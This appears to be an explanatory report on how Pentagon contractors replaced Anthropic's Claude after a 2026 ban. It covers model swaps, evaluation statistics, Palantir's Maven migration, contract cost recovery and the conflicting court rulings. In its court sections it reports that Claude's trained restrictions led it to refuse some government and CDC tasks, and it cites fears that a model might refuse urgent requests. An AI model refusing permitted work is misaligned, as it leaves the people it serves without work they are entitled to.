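A contractor that had found Claude in a product still had to deliver a working one. If Claude only polished reports, staff could stop using it or switch to another vendor. But if it read documents or searched databases inside the product, the contractor had to replace it with another model. According to a source close to Palantir in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, installing the new model is quick, but redoing everything that developers and users have built around the old one takes longer.

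### The steps of a swap

A hypothetical integrator has a product that reads aircraft maintenance reports at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's level for its more sensitive unclassified information. For each report, Claude identifies the part that failed, looks it up in a parts database and writes a short summary.

The integrator first needs a model approved at Level 5, in a cloud its product can reach. The approval may cover only certain versions, as AWS's did in May 2025, so the integrator may be able to use a vendor's older model but not its newest.

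An integrator's cloud provider further limits its choice of replacement model. A defense official said in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) that Claude had been the easiest model to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's joint cloud program. In February, Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. An integrator that has to change clouds too must move its data and redo part of its security setup.

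Next, the integrator changes the code that connects the product to the model. Different vendors' models take much the same content but in different formats. The standing instructions may go in a different field, documents are attached differently, and the answer has a different structure. Size limits also differ, so the program may have to split a long report that fit in a single request to Claude.

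Tool calls need more care. A language model cannot search the parts database directly, so the integrator gives it a description of a search tool. To use the tool, the model produces a structured request, such as a search for a part number, and the integrator's program runs the search and returns the result. Translating the format of these requests is routine, but the new model may also use the tool differently. It may skip a search that Claude would have made, or put a part's name in the field for its number. The integrator will find such faults only by running the product on real reports.

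Prompts usually need rewriting too. Suppose the integrator adjusted an instruction until Claude reliably answered "not stated" when a report named no failed part. Another model given the same instruction may guess a part. A senior official said that in the Pentagon's own trials of rival models, the models responded differently to the same prompts, and varying the prompts helped get the best out of each (*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, 2026).

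Once the new version passes its tests, the integrator has to update the authorization to operate. Another supplier's model changes the system the official approved, so the integrator revises the system's documents, records where the data now goes and repeats any security checks the official asks for.

Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security estimated in Air Force Times (2026) that replacing one system with another would take 12 to 18 months. That is probably too high for a product that changes only its model. But Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, also expected delays. She told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating," and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

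Finally, users have to learn the new model's weaknesses. After months with Claude, analysts knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on machines), expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition because users would be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. In the maintenance product, analysts used to looking for omitted parts might overlook an invented part number. The heaviest users, who had built the most customized workflows, had the most to relearn.

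### Testing the replacement

Suppose the integrator has 1,000 maintenance reports for which specialists have recorded the correct answers. It gives 500 to Claude and the other 500 to the replacement. Claude is right on 460 (92%) and the replacement on 445 (89%).

The gap is 3 percentage points, but some of it could be luck, since one model may have received easier reports. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such test to another:

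√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9 points

The 95% confidence interval, roughly two standard errors either side of the measured gap, runs from the replacement being 0.6 points better to 6.6 points worse. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur in about one test in ten. The test therefore cannot establish whether the replacement is worse or equally good, so the integrator should not tell its customer that testing found no loss of quality.

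One remedy is to test more reports. With 2,000 reports for each model and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points and the interval would run from 1.2 to 4.8 points worse. That would show that the replacement is worse, but specialists would have to check 4,000 reports.

A paired test, in which both models read the same reports, is often cheaper. Suppose that on 500 shared reports the results are:

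- both models right: 435
- only Claude right: 25
- only the replacement right: 10
- both models wrong: 30

The scores are still 92% and 89%, but the gap now comes entirely from the 35 reports that only one model got right. Claude got 25 of those right. The standard error drops to about 1.2 points, and the confidence interval puts the replacement 0.7 to 5.3 points behind Claude. The integrator has found a real difference with half as many reports as in the original test. Pairing helps because the two models mostly fail on the same reports. If their errors were unrelated, pairing would not make the estimate more precise.

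The programmers can also read the 25 reports that only Claude got right and adjust the prompts. They then need new reports for the final test, because a prompt tuned to fix those 25 will score higher on them than on reports it wasn't tuned on.

A worse model may still be good enough. If the customer can accept a loss of up to 5 points, the larger test shows that the replacement qualifies, since the test's interval for the loss ends at 4.8. The paired test narrowly fails to show this. The integrator should agree on the acceptable loss with the customer before seeing the results, and count serious errors separately, because misreading an engine fault matters more than misreading a seat repair.

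A paired test also requires the integrator to collect Claude's answers to the shared reports before it gives up access. A company that dropped Claude in the first week of March without saving any answers lost the best baseline for judging its replacement.

### What an adaptable software layer saves

An integrator can put a layer of software between its product and the model. The product sends every request in one format, and the layer translates it for whichever model the integrator has chosen. Amazon Bedrock and Palantir's software provide such a layer.

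The layer removes most of the interface work, including the formatting of tool calls. It also makes a switch easy to reverse, and it makes paired tests easier by letting the integrator send each report to two models at once. The integrator still has to write new prompts, evaluate the answers and teach users what to distrust.

If the official's authorization already covers several models at the right security level, switching between them may need little further review. If it covers only Claude, the layer saves programmers time but leaves much of the security work to do. An integrator therefore benefits most from the layer if it gets a second model approved before it needs one.

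### The substitute models and where they were available

In February, Claude had little competition on classified networks. Defense One reported that those networks had two large models and that only Claude was a frontier model. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the same networks, Scientific American reported, but the announcement alone did not give contractors a model they could use.

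The table shows how the choice of models widened. The dates for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, come from Fortune (2026), Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026) and Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported the sales through Amazon. The classified agreements appear in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

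| Date | Models or vendors | Where |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google's Gemini | GenAI.mil, unclassified |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's models | Amazon's cloud services for US agencies |
| 27 April | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash | GenAI.mil, unclassified |
| 1 May | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Agreements for Impact Levels 6 and 7, classified |
| 31 August | OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok | GenAI.mil, unclassified |

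SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office noted in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

Contractors learned from the May announcement which vendors to talk to, but the Pentagon did not say when any model would be ready to use. Some of the eight companies were still finalizing their contracts. An agreement to deploy a model on a classified network also doesn't authorize a contractor's product that calls that model. An integrator planning for September still needed a working connection and time to test it.

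In February a Pentagon official told Defense One that he expected more frontier models to be widely available on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, before summer. New versions of Gemini arrived in April, but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August, 29 days before the deadline for contractors to stop using Claude.

GenAI.mil was a poor substitute for a model built into a product. The Pentagon counted contractors among the platform's users, so some could draft documents there. But an official with access told Vincent in September that the platform had no API, so other programs could not call its models. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, assistants that carry out several steps of a task, although the Pentagon had said in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The official may have meant agents that can reach email and other software,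 but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

### The Maven migration

In early March, Reuters could not determine how long Palantir would need to rebuild the parts of Maven that depended on Claude, such as prompts and workflows. A week later, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

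Early estimates of the time needed to replace Claude across the classified networks ranged from three months to a year or more. Defense One's sources said this would involve much of the same work a contractor would face, including reconfiguring the data that went into the models and checking that the replacements performed as expected. They said the military would also have to reconsider how it shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely too. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

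Progress varied between users. On 20 March, Marine Corps colonel Arlon Smith said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff elsewhere were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Developers did not want to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

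Palantir had to change the model inside Maven while the Pentagon was expanding its use of the system. The Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record" in March, which makes it easier for the rest of the military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

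Three accounts describe the end of the migration:

| Date | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Under Secretary Emil Michael | Maven and all other Palantir work had moved "months ago"; about 90% of classified work had moved overall |
| Early October | The BBC's sources | Claude had still been in Maven a week before |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | Anthropic's models had "already been replaced," with no operational impact |

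Sankar and the BBC's sources could both be right if the last use of Claude ended around the beginning of October. Michael's account is harder to reconcile with theirs. Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions off Claude during the summer while some user-built tools still relied on it. Or Michael may have been describing most of Maven's users, and a few commands were late. No public evidence confirms either explanation.

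Bloomberg reported on 25 May that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for operations against Iran, and tests of rival models were running on a separate platform. If the report was current, Michael's "months ago" cannot mean much earlier than June. Michael and Sankar both had an interest in reporting a smooth and early finish, so their statements alone don't establish when the work ended. Claude was very probably out of Maven by 11 October, but it is uncertain whether it left in the summer or only around the 29 September deadline.

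By all of these accounts, Palantir's move took less than eight months from the February ban, which is quicker than the estimates of a year or more, though apparently longer than three months. It may not be a good guide for other contractors, because Palantir had software designed to work with several models and a customer that badly wanted the migration to succeed.

In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar named the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can download and run on its own servers. He was describing the Pentagon's models generally, but according to Michael, Maven itself includes ChatGPT and Grok. Users who build AI applications choose the model for each one, so no single model replaced Claude.

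### Smaller contractors

Smaller companies have disclosed much less about replacing Claude. Neither McNamee's report on the J2 Ventures startups nor Washington Technology's on Labrynth's move to Gemini gives test results or the time the work took.

A small company may have fewer prompts to rewrite than Palantir, but it goes through the same kind of security review and may have no dedicated tester. It may also struggle to collect thousands of reports with known answers, so a paired test on a few hundred is especially useful.

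Customers' resistance made replacing Claude harder. One IT contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the change because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." A contractor in that position had to persuade users all over again to accept a model they hadn't asked for.

### The evidence on quality

Michael gave the most favorable account. He told reporters in September that Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no measurements, and he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Users can also prefer a faster model that is less accurate, and accuracy matters more when an analyst relies on a summary.

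Accounts from March were much less favorable. The IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. These complaints are good evidence of early disruption but little evidence of quality in September, because they date from the first weeks of the transition, before most of the replacements were in place, and vendors have since released newer models.

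The Pentagon began its own trials at the start of March with 25 "power users," people who already relied heavily on the department's AI tools, across five regional commands. The senior official told The Star that some had expected to prefer Anthropic but that they resisted other models less than the Pentagon had feared. The official would not share scores or rankings, which limits what contractors can learn from the trials, but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

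In September an official who paid privately for Claude told Vincent that 20 minutes with it at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections to email and other software, which would have limited a better model on the same platform too, so the difference should not be attributed to the model alone.

Sankar's claim of no operational impact may be true in a narrow sense, because operations can continue while analysts take longer over their work or check more of it by hand. Without published tests, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much of that happened.

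### Michael's argument for several vendors

Michael argued that relying only on Claude would have been a mistake even without the dispute over usage terms. He said the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week, so a military tied to one vendor could be left with a model that had fallen behind. He also argued that different models suit different missions.

His other reason was the risk of interruption. In May he called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," and said Anthropic had not wanted to work with the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. In February he had imagined a model inferring what its users were doing during a mission and then shutting off. The district court found that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, which partly addresses that fear. But a model could still refuse a request, and a vendor could decline to supply the next version, so a tested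 alternative would be useful.

Usage terms remain a problem even with several vendors to choose from. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash, according to Scientific American. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that some executives at OpenAI and Google shared concerns about how the military might use their models. One source thought the "all lawful use" requirement hardly mattered for unclassified tasks such as making slides. A contractor building a classified product should read a new vendor's terms as carefully as the model's test results.

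The eight companies with classified agreements also offer less variety than eight separate model vendors would. Michael described some, including Microsoft and AWS, as infrastructure companies. Two models in the same cloud could both become unavailable if the cloud failed. A choice of models inside Maven also does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. That dependence grew as Maven took over the work of other systems.

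Each model a contractor adds needs its own prompts and tests, and users have to remember which model makes which mistakes. Keeping a second model ready makes the most sense for a product the military could not go several months without. For an office tool, it may be enough to know which substitute is approved and to keep a set of test documents.

The Pentagon promised in its May announcement to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock," meaning dependence on one AI supplier. That is a plan for the Pentagon itself and does not itself require contractors to support more than one model. If a customer writes that requirement into a contract, the contractor should ask whether the second model must be running or only tested and approved.

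## Who pays for the removal

A contractor has its best chance of recovering the cost of removing Claude when its contracting officer orders the removal in writing, under a contract signed before the ban. It will probably have to pay for the removal itself if it acted on its own initiative, or if it signed the contract later and could have included the cost in its price. Many companies are somewhere between these cases because they received instructions to act in a letter or form that did not change their contract.

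### Equitable adjustment

Most government contracts have a changes clause, which lets the contracting officer alter the work after signing if the government pays for any extra cost. The standard version for fixed-price contracts is the FAR's *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* (1987). If a written order makes any part of the work slower or more expensive, the officer must make an "equitable adjustment" to the price, the schedule or both. The adjustment normally covers reasonable extra costs plus profit, less any savings. The contractor must do the changed work even if the two sides disagree about the price.

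The clause lets the officer change only what it lists. For supplies, the list covers shipping, delivery, and the designs and specifications of goods made specially for the government. Removing Claude from custom targeting software changes the software's design, but forbidding the use of Claude Code to write the same software does not, and the supply version of the clause doesn't mention working methods. The versions for services are broader because they let the officer change the description of the services. For any change outside the list, the officer needs the contractor's agreement, and the contractor can negotiate a price before giving it.

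Software that the Pentagon buys as a commercial product usually comes under a different clause, which allows changes only if both sides agree in writing. The supplier can refuse a change or ask for more money, but the Pentagon can end the contract for its own convenience and buy elsewhere. Other transaction agreements, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, follow whatever terms the parties negotiated.

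### Constructive changes

A contractor may also recover its costs if the government changed the work without a formal order, which lawyers call a constructive change. The contractor must show that it did more than the contract required and that someone with authority told it to, expressly or by implication. In its JD Supra article, McCarter & English said most small contractors do not know they may have this right. The firm warned that neither a social media post nor a contracting officer's spoken guidance would be enough.

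The Air Force Research Laboratory's July letter, which anticipated contract modifications, would be good evidence of an order if a contracting officer had sent or endorsed it. An email from a program manager is weaker evidence, because program managers usually cannot change contracts, but it may still count as an order if the contracting officer later approved it. Crowell & Moring's *Show Me the Money or GFE* describes a case in which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most government contract disputes, told a lower court to decide whether an officer had "ratified" subordinates' directions. A contractor that receives such an email should forward it to the contracting officer and ask for written confirmation before spending much money.

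### The government's likely defenses

No ruling on the cost of removing Claude has come to light, so the arguments below rest on contract terms and older cases.

The government could argue that the contractor already agreed to do this work when it accepted DFARS clause *252.239-7018 Supply Chain Risk* (2022), which requires it to mitigate that risk. The contractor can reply that the clause doesn't name a supplier or mention price, and that nobody had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when the contractor signed.

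The contractor has a better argument for being paid under *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders*, because a new FASCSA order prohibits nothing until the government adds it to the contract. The FAR's *4.2304 Procedures* requires contracting officers to make that modification within six months of the program office deciding it is necessary. The modification would not be needed if the contractor had already agreed to obey every future order at the original price.

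The rules do not specify who pays for the removal. Nelson Mullins' *More Supply Chain Restrictions Ahead* raised the question in 2023, when the FASCSA rule was open for comment, and noted that most of the affected contracts would probably be fixed-price. The contractor will probably have to pay for the searches and reports that the clause already requires. It also has a weaker case for recovering removal costs on contracts that several agencies share, because the clause in those contracts requires it to remove a prohibited product promptly once notified by the contracting officer.

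The government can also argue in its defense that the contractor chose Claude. A fixed-price contractor usually picks its own methods and pays if they go wrong. If the contract called only for software that summarizes reports, the government can say it never required Claude. The contractor can reply that Claude had not failed and that the government had prohibited a method the contract allowed. This reply is more persuasive if the specification named Claude, or if the government accepted a proposal that did.

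McCarter & English added that the government had created the dependence by putting Claude on an approved vendor list and pushing contractors to adopt commercial AI. That is a reasonable point about fairness, but allowing contractors to use a product does not commit the government to accepting it for the life of a contract. A contractor would have a stronger claim if the government had promised it access to Claude. In the case Crowell & Moring described, the Federal Circuit would not let the government withdraw promised equipment "without consequence."

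### The sovereign acts defense

As a sovereign, the government generally does not compensate its contractors for the side effects of public and general acts such as laws and embargoes. This defense goes back to *Horowitz v. United States*, a 1925 Supreme Court case. Horowitz had bought silk from the government, but a government embargo delayed the shipment and the price of silk fell. He lost because the government, as a contractor, is liable only as far as a private party would be.

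Later cases about military security favored the government. In *Conner Bros Construction v Army* (Federal Circuit, 2008), the Army had shut a builder out of its site on a base for 41 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The builder argued that the order could not be general because no other contractor had to leave the compound, but it lost. In *Garco Construction, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army*, a contract appeals board treated an Air Force officer's memo on base access as a sovereign act and denied damages from the date of the memo onward. The Pentagon could compare that memo with Davies's.

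A contractor would answer that those orders controlled who could enter a military base, while Davies's memo told officials what to require in their contracts, which is a customer's decision about what to buy and on what terms. The contractor could also point out that the ban singled out one company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale for its measures against Anthropic. But the argument that the ban singled out one company may not help much, since contractors were not the target and the builder in the Army case had made a similar argument.

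According to a 1996 Supreme Court opinion, even a public and general act excuses the government only if the government shows that the act made it impossible to keep its side of the contract. Legal Planet's *Federal Circuit Rules for Water Contractors* (2009) describes a case in which this defense failed because a federal agency had not shown that a new law prevented it from delivering the water it had promised. The ban does not prevent the Pentagon from paying for a replacement model.

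The sovereign acts defense is probably weakest when a contracting officer has formally modified the contract, because the changes clause provides for an adjustment. A contractor that acted only on the Pentagon-wide memo has a weaker claim, because the less the ban looks like an order under its contract, the harder it is to prove a constructive change and the easier it is for the government to call the ban a sovereign act.

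### Why subcontractors claim through the prime contractor

A subcontractor usually cannot bring a claim against the government because its contract is with the company above it, so it has to seek payment from that company. If the government caused the extra cost, the prime contractor can include it in its own claim and pass on what it recovers. The dispute over base access reached the appeals board this way, with the subcontractor pursuing its request through Garco, the prime contractor.

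This leaves the subcontractor dependent on a prime contractor that may not want to quarrel with its customer. To recover the subcontractor's costs from the government, the prime contractor generally must also have paid the subcontractor or still be liable to it. A subcontractor that signs a broad release may therefore give up both its claim against the prime contractor and any chance of payment from the government.

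### The same $224,000 under different agreements

Suppose a company assigns four engineers to replace Claude in a product. Each works 40 hours a week for six weeks, for a combined 960 hours. At $150 an hour, including overhead but not profit, their labor costs $144,000. Testing costs another $80,000, bringing the total to $224,000.

Under a **fixed-price contract**, if the contracting officer orders the change in writing before work begins, the company can request the full $224,000 plus profit, or $246,400 at a 10% profit. If the company removes Claude without an order, the contract price stays the same and the company pays for the removal. If the order arrives two weeks into the work, the company has already spent $48,000 on engineers. It can still try to recover that money by arguing that an earlier instruction was a constructive change, but the remaining $176,000 is easier to recover.

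**Cost-reimbursement contract.** The government pays the company's allowable costs as they arise, so the company can bill the $224,000 if it is reasonable and belongs to this contract. The company does not first have to prove that the government changed the contract. The main risk is exceeding the limit on the contract's estimated cost. If only $100,000 remains under that limit, the government need not pay the other $124,000 unless the contracting officer raises the limit. The company's fixed fee does not rise with its costs, although a formal change could justify a larger fee.

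**Subcontract without the clause.** Suppose the company is a subcontractor on a fixed-price agreement that has neither a supply chain clause nor a changes clause, and the prime contractor asks it to remove Claude. Unless another term requires removal, the company can ask for $224,000 plus profit before it agrees, though insisting on payment may lose it the next order. If it does the work first, it may get nothing. The prime contractor may also have trouble passing the cost to the government if it forgot to include a FASCSA clause that its own contract required in the subcontract.

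In all these cases, the company can charge the contract only for work done for that contract. If the same engineers also rebuilt a commercial product, the company has to divide their hours.

### Notices, records and certificates

The standard fixed-price clause gives a contractor 30 days after receiving a written order to assert its right to an adjustment. The contracting officer may accept a later proposal before final payment but does not have to. A contractor that received the laboratory's letter of 9 July that day and treated it as a written order would have had until 8 August. It could have sent a short notice first and worked out the amount later.

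Some contracts also have a Notification of Changes clause, which requires the contractor to report government conduct that it considers a change to the contract. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 43 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) describes the clause as mainly for major weapon systems and research. Deadlines may differ in contracts that use the rewritten FAR, so a company should check its own contracts.

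McCarter & English said that after the Huawei and ZTE ban, the contractors that got paid had recorded their costs as they arose and tied them to specific contracts. Those that tried to reconstruct their costs later mostly recovered nothing. For Claude, a useful file would contain:

- the written direction, with the sender's name and authority
- the proposal, specification or security approval showing that the contract allowed Claude
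- time sheets with a separate charge code for the replacement
- invoices for testing and for the new model, and a record of any savings on Claude
- the schedule before and after the change
- test results showing why the extra work was necessary

Mayer Brown also advised companies to record any need for direction from the customer. If the contracting officer sends a modification adding the ban, the company should check it for a release of claims before signing. Otherwise, it may be agreeing that the existing price covers everything.

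A contractor usually begins by negotiating a request for equitable adjustment with the contracting officer. If negotiation fails, it can submit a formal claim, stating a definite sum and the legal basis for payment. The officer must then issue a decision, which the contractor can appeal. Requests and claims have different certification thresholds, set out in the DFARS's *243.204-71 Certification of requests for equitable adjustment* and the FAR's *33.207 Contractor certification*. Contractors must separately certify detailed cost or pricing data for much larger sums, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026).

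| Requirement | Threshold | At $224,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a request for equitable adjustment | Above the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000 since October 2025 | Not required |
| Certify a claim | Above $100,000 | Required |
| Certify cost or pricing data | $2.5 million for contracts signed by 30 June 2026; $10 million for later ones | Not required |

For the first two thresholds, the company adds cost decreases to cost increases instead of subtracting them. If it also saved $30,000 in Claude fees, it would request $194,000 before profit but count $254,000 toward the threshold.

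The DFARS's *252.243-7002 Requests for Equitable Adjustment* (2022) limits a request to the cost of performing the change and bars costs that the government has already reimbursed. A later claim needs a new certificate, even if the company signed one for the request. In the new certificate, the signer also states that the amount accurately reflects what the company believes the government owes.

### Known costs and the burden on small firms

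No contractor is known to have published what it spent on removing Claude or to have filed a claim for that cost. Some may still have asked for payment, since companies and contracting officers usually negotiate such requests in private. A contractor also generally has six years to submit a formal claim.

The closest official cost estimate predates the ban and excludes replacement costs. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) Orders* (2023) put the public cost of complying with the FASCSA rule at about $105 million a year. That covers learning the rule, searching for orders, checking supply chains and filing reports. The government expected the rule to affect all 61,797 small businesses that win federal contracts or orders in an average year. About half might have to check their supply chains after a new FASCSA order, and 927 might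 find something to report.

Those figures are a poor guide to the Anthropic ban because the government had not yet issued any FASCSA orders when it made them, so it based its assumptions on similar restrictions. It also estimated an average of two hours per response, including the search for information. That seems far too low for a company that has to check cloud logs, coding tools and every supplier's software for Claude.

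There is no count of small firms that removed Claude or lost work because of it. McCarter & English wrote of thousands of small and midsize subcontractors facing unplanned costs with "no budget line," but gave no source for the number. In the example, a company with $3 million in annual revenue would have to spend about 7% of that revenue on the replacement, and pay its engineers months before any adjustment arrived.

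Trying to recover the money adds to the expense. A company can generally treat the cost of preparing a request for payment as an allowable contract cost, but not the cost of pursuing a claim against the government. A small company that wins may recover some legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act, unless the government's position was substantially justified. For a bill of $20,000 or $30,000, many small firms would probably do better to negotiate payment before starting the work than to litigate afterwards.

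## August to December 2026: the courts' decisions and contractors' position since

Anthropic's two lawsuits produced opposite results within a month. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. On 25 September a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under Section 4713, the FASCSA provision. The second ruling came on a Friday, and contractors had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work by the following Tuesday, which left companies that had waited for the ruling one full working day.

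### The ban on dealing with Anthropic

Lin called Hegseth's order a "secondary boycott," pressure on a company through the other companies that do business with it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the order. They asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it literally, because he lacked the power to issue it. She refused because Hegseth had issued the order in unqualified terms, effective immediately, and had never withdrawn it. At the March hearing, the government's lawyers had also declined to agree to an injunction against it.

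She also reasoned that because the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, it could enforce the boycott by "quietly declining to enter into future contracts" with companies that ignored it. The judgment removes the order, but a company that loses a competition because an official still follows it may never find out why.

### Why the Section 3252 designation failed

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The Senate report on the law dealt with counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements."

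By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings users cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin answered that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

The government also argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules restrict subcontractors too, and that the record contained no explanation of why those rules were inadequate.

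Lin found procedural failures too. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. She also made her March findings on retaliation and lack of notice final.

### Whether the judgment reached the removal memos

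Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's order and to issue a permanent injunction, with the terms in a separate order. The government had asked her to leave both in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes. She refused because the errors were serious and the government had not shown that five months under the preliminary injunction had caused any harm. She also denied its request for a seven-day delay.

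Lin's ruling against the designation very probably covers Davies's March memo too. She defined the "Supply Chain Designation" to include the materials that put it into operation, and the record pages she cited for those materials contain the memo. She separately held that the Pentagon had no legal authority for its order to stop using Anthropic's products, because that order relied on the designation and on Hegseth's post.

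This made little practical difference, because the April memo had already replaced the March one. The April memo probably survived, since Lin's account of the facts does not mention it and her reasons for granting relief leave the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Contractors could still dispute the Pentagon's power to choose their tools, but that became much harder after the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate legal basis for excluding Claude from their work.

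### The D.C. Circuit's reasons

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued integration of Claude into its information systems, by the Pentagon or its contractors, posed a national security risk. FASCSA also covers subcontracts, so an integrator cannot avoid the exclusion by arguing that it, not Anthropic, sold the product to the Pentagon.

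The majority based its factual case on limits on what Claude would do. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains some restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority thought the refusals and the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

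Lin had drawn different conclusions from similar incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. No one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. These facts count strongly against an accusation of planned sabotage, but they do less to address a commander's worry that a model may refuse an urgent request.

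Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model remotely, but the model can still refuse a request if it was trained to.

The majority also deferred to the Pentagon because the case involved national security assessments. Both judges had signaled this at the May argument, when they asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box." The majority concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic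 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

That reasoning would also apply to other AI models, since users cannot fully inspect or predict them. A contractor that replaced Claude with another vendor's model could face the same problem if that vendor later quarrels with the Pentagon over restrictions.

On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found the notice adequate. FASCSA normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency can delay both if it finds an urgent national security need. Anthropic received the notice a day after the decision and was able to contest it. In its request for a stay, the company had pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting Claude for up to six more months while barring contractors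 from using it. That is a fair objection to the claim of urgency, although a military that depends on a product may need time to remove it safely.

### Two definitions of "supply chain risk"

The two courts applied different statutes, and the differences in wording explain part of the disagreement.

| | California judgment | D.C. Circuit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
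| Who may create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final verb in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is hostile intent needed? | Yes | No |
| Speech claim | The government retaliated against criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Notice | Should have come first | Prompt notice afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

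Under FASCSA, a supply chain risk is the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The definition covers these acts only if the person does them "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works.

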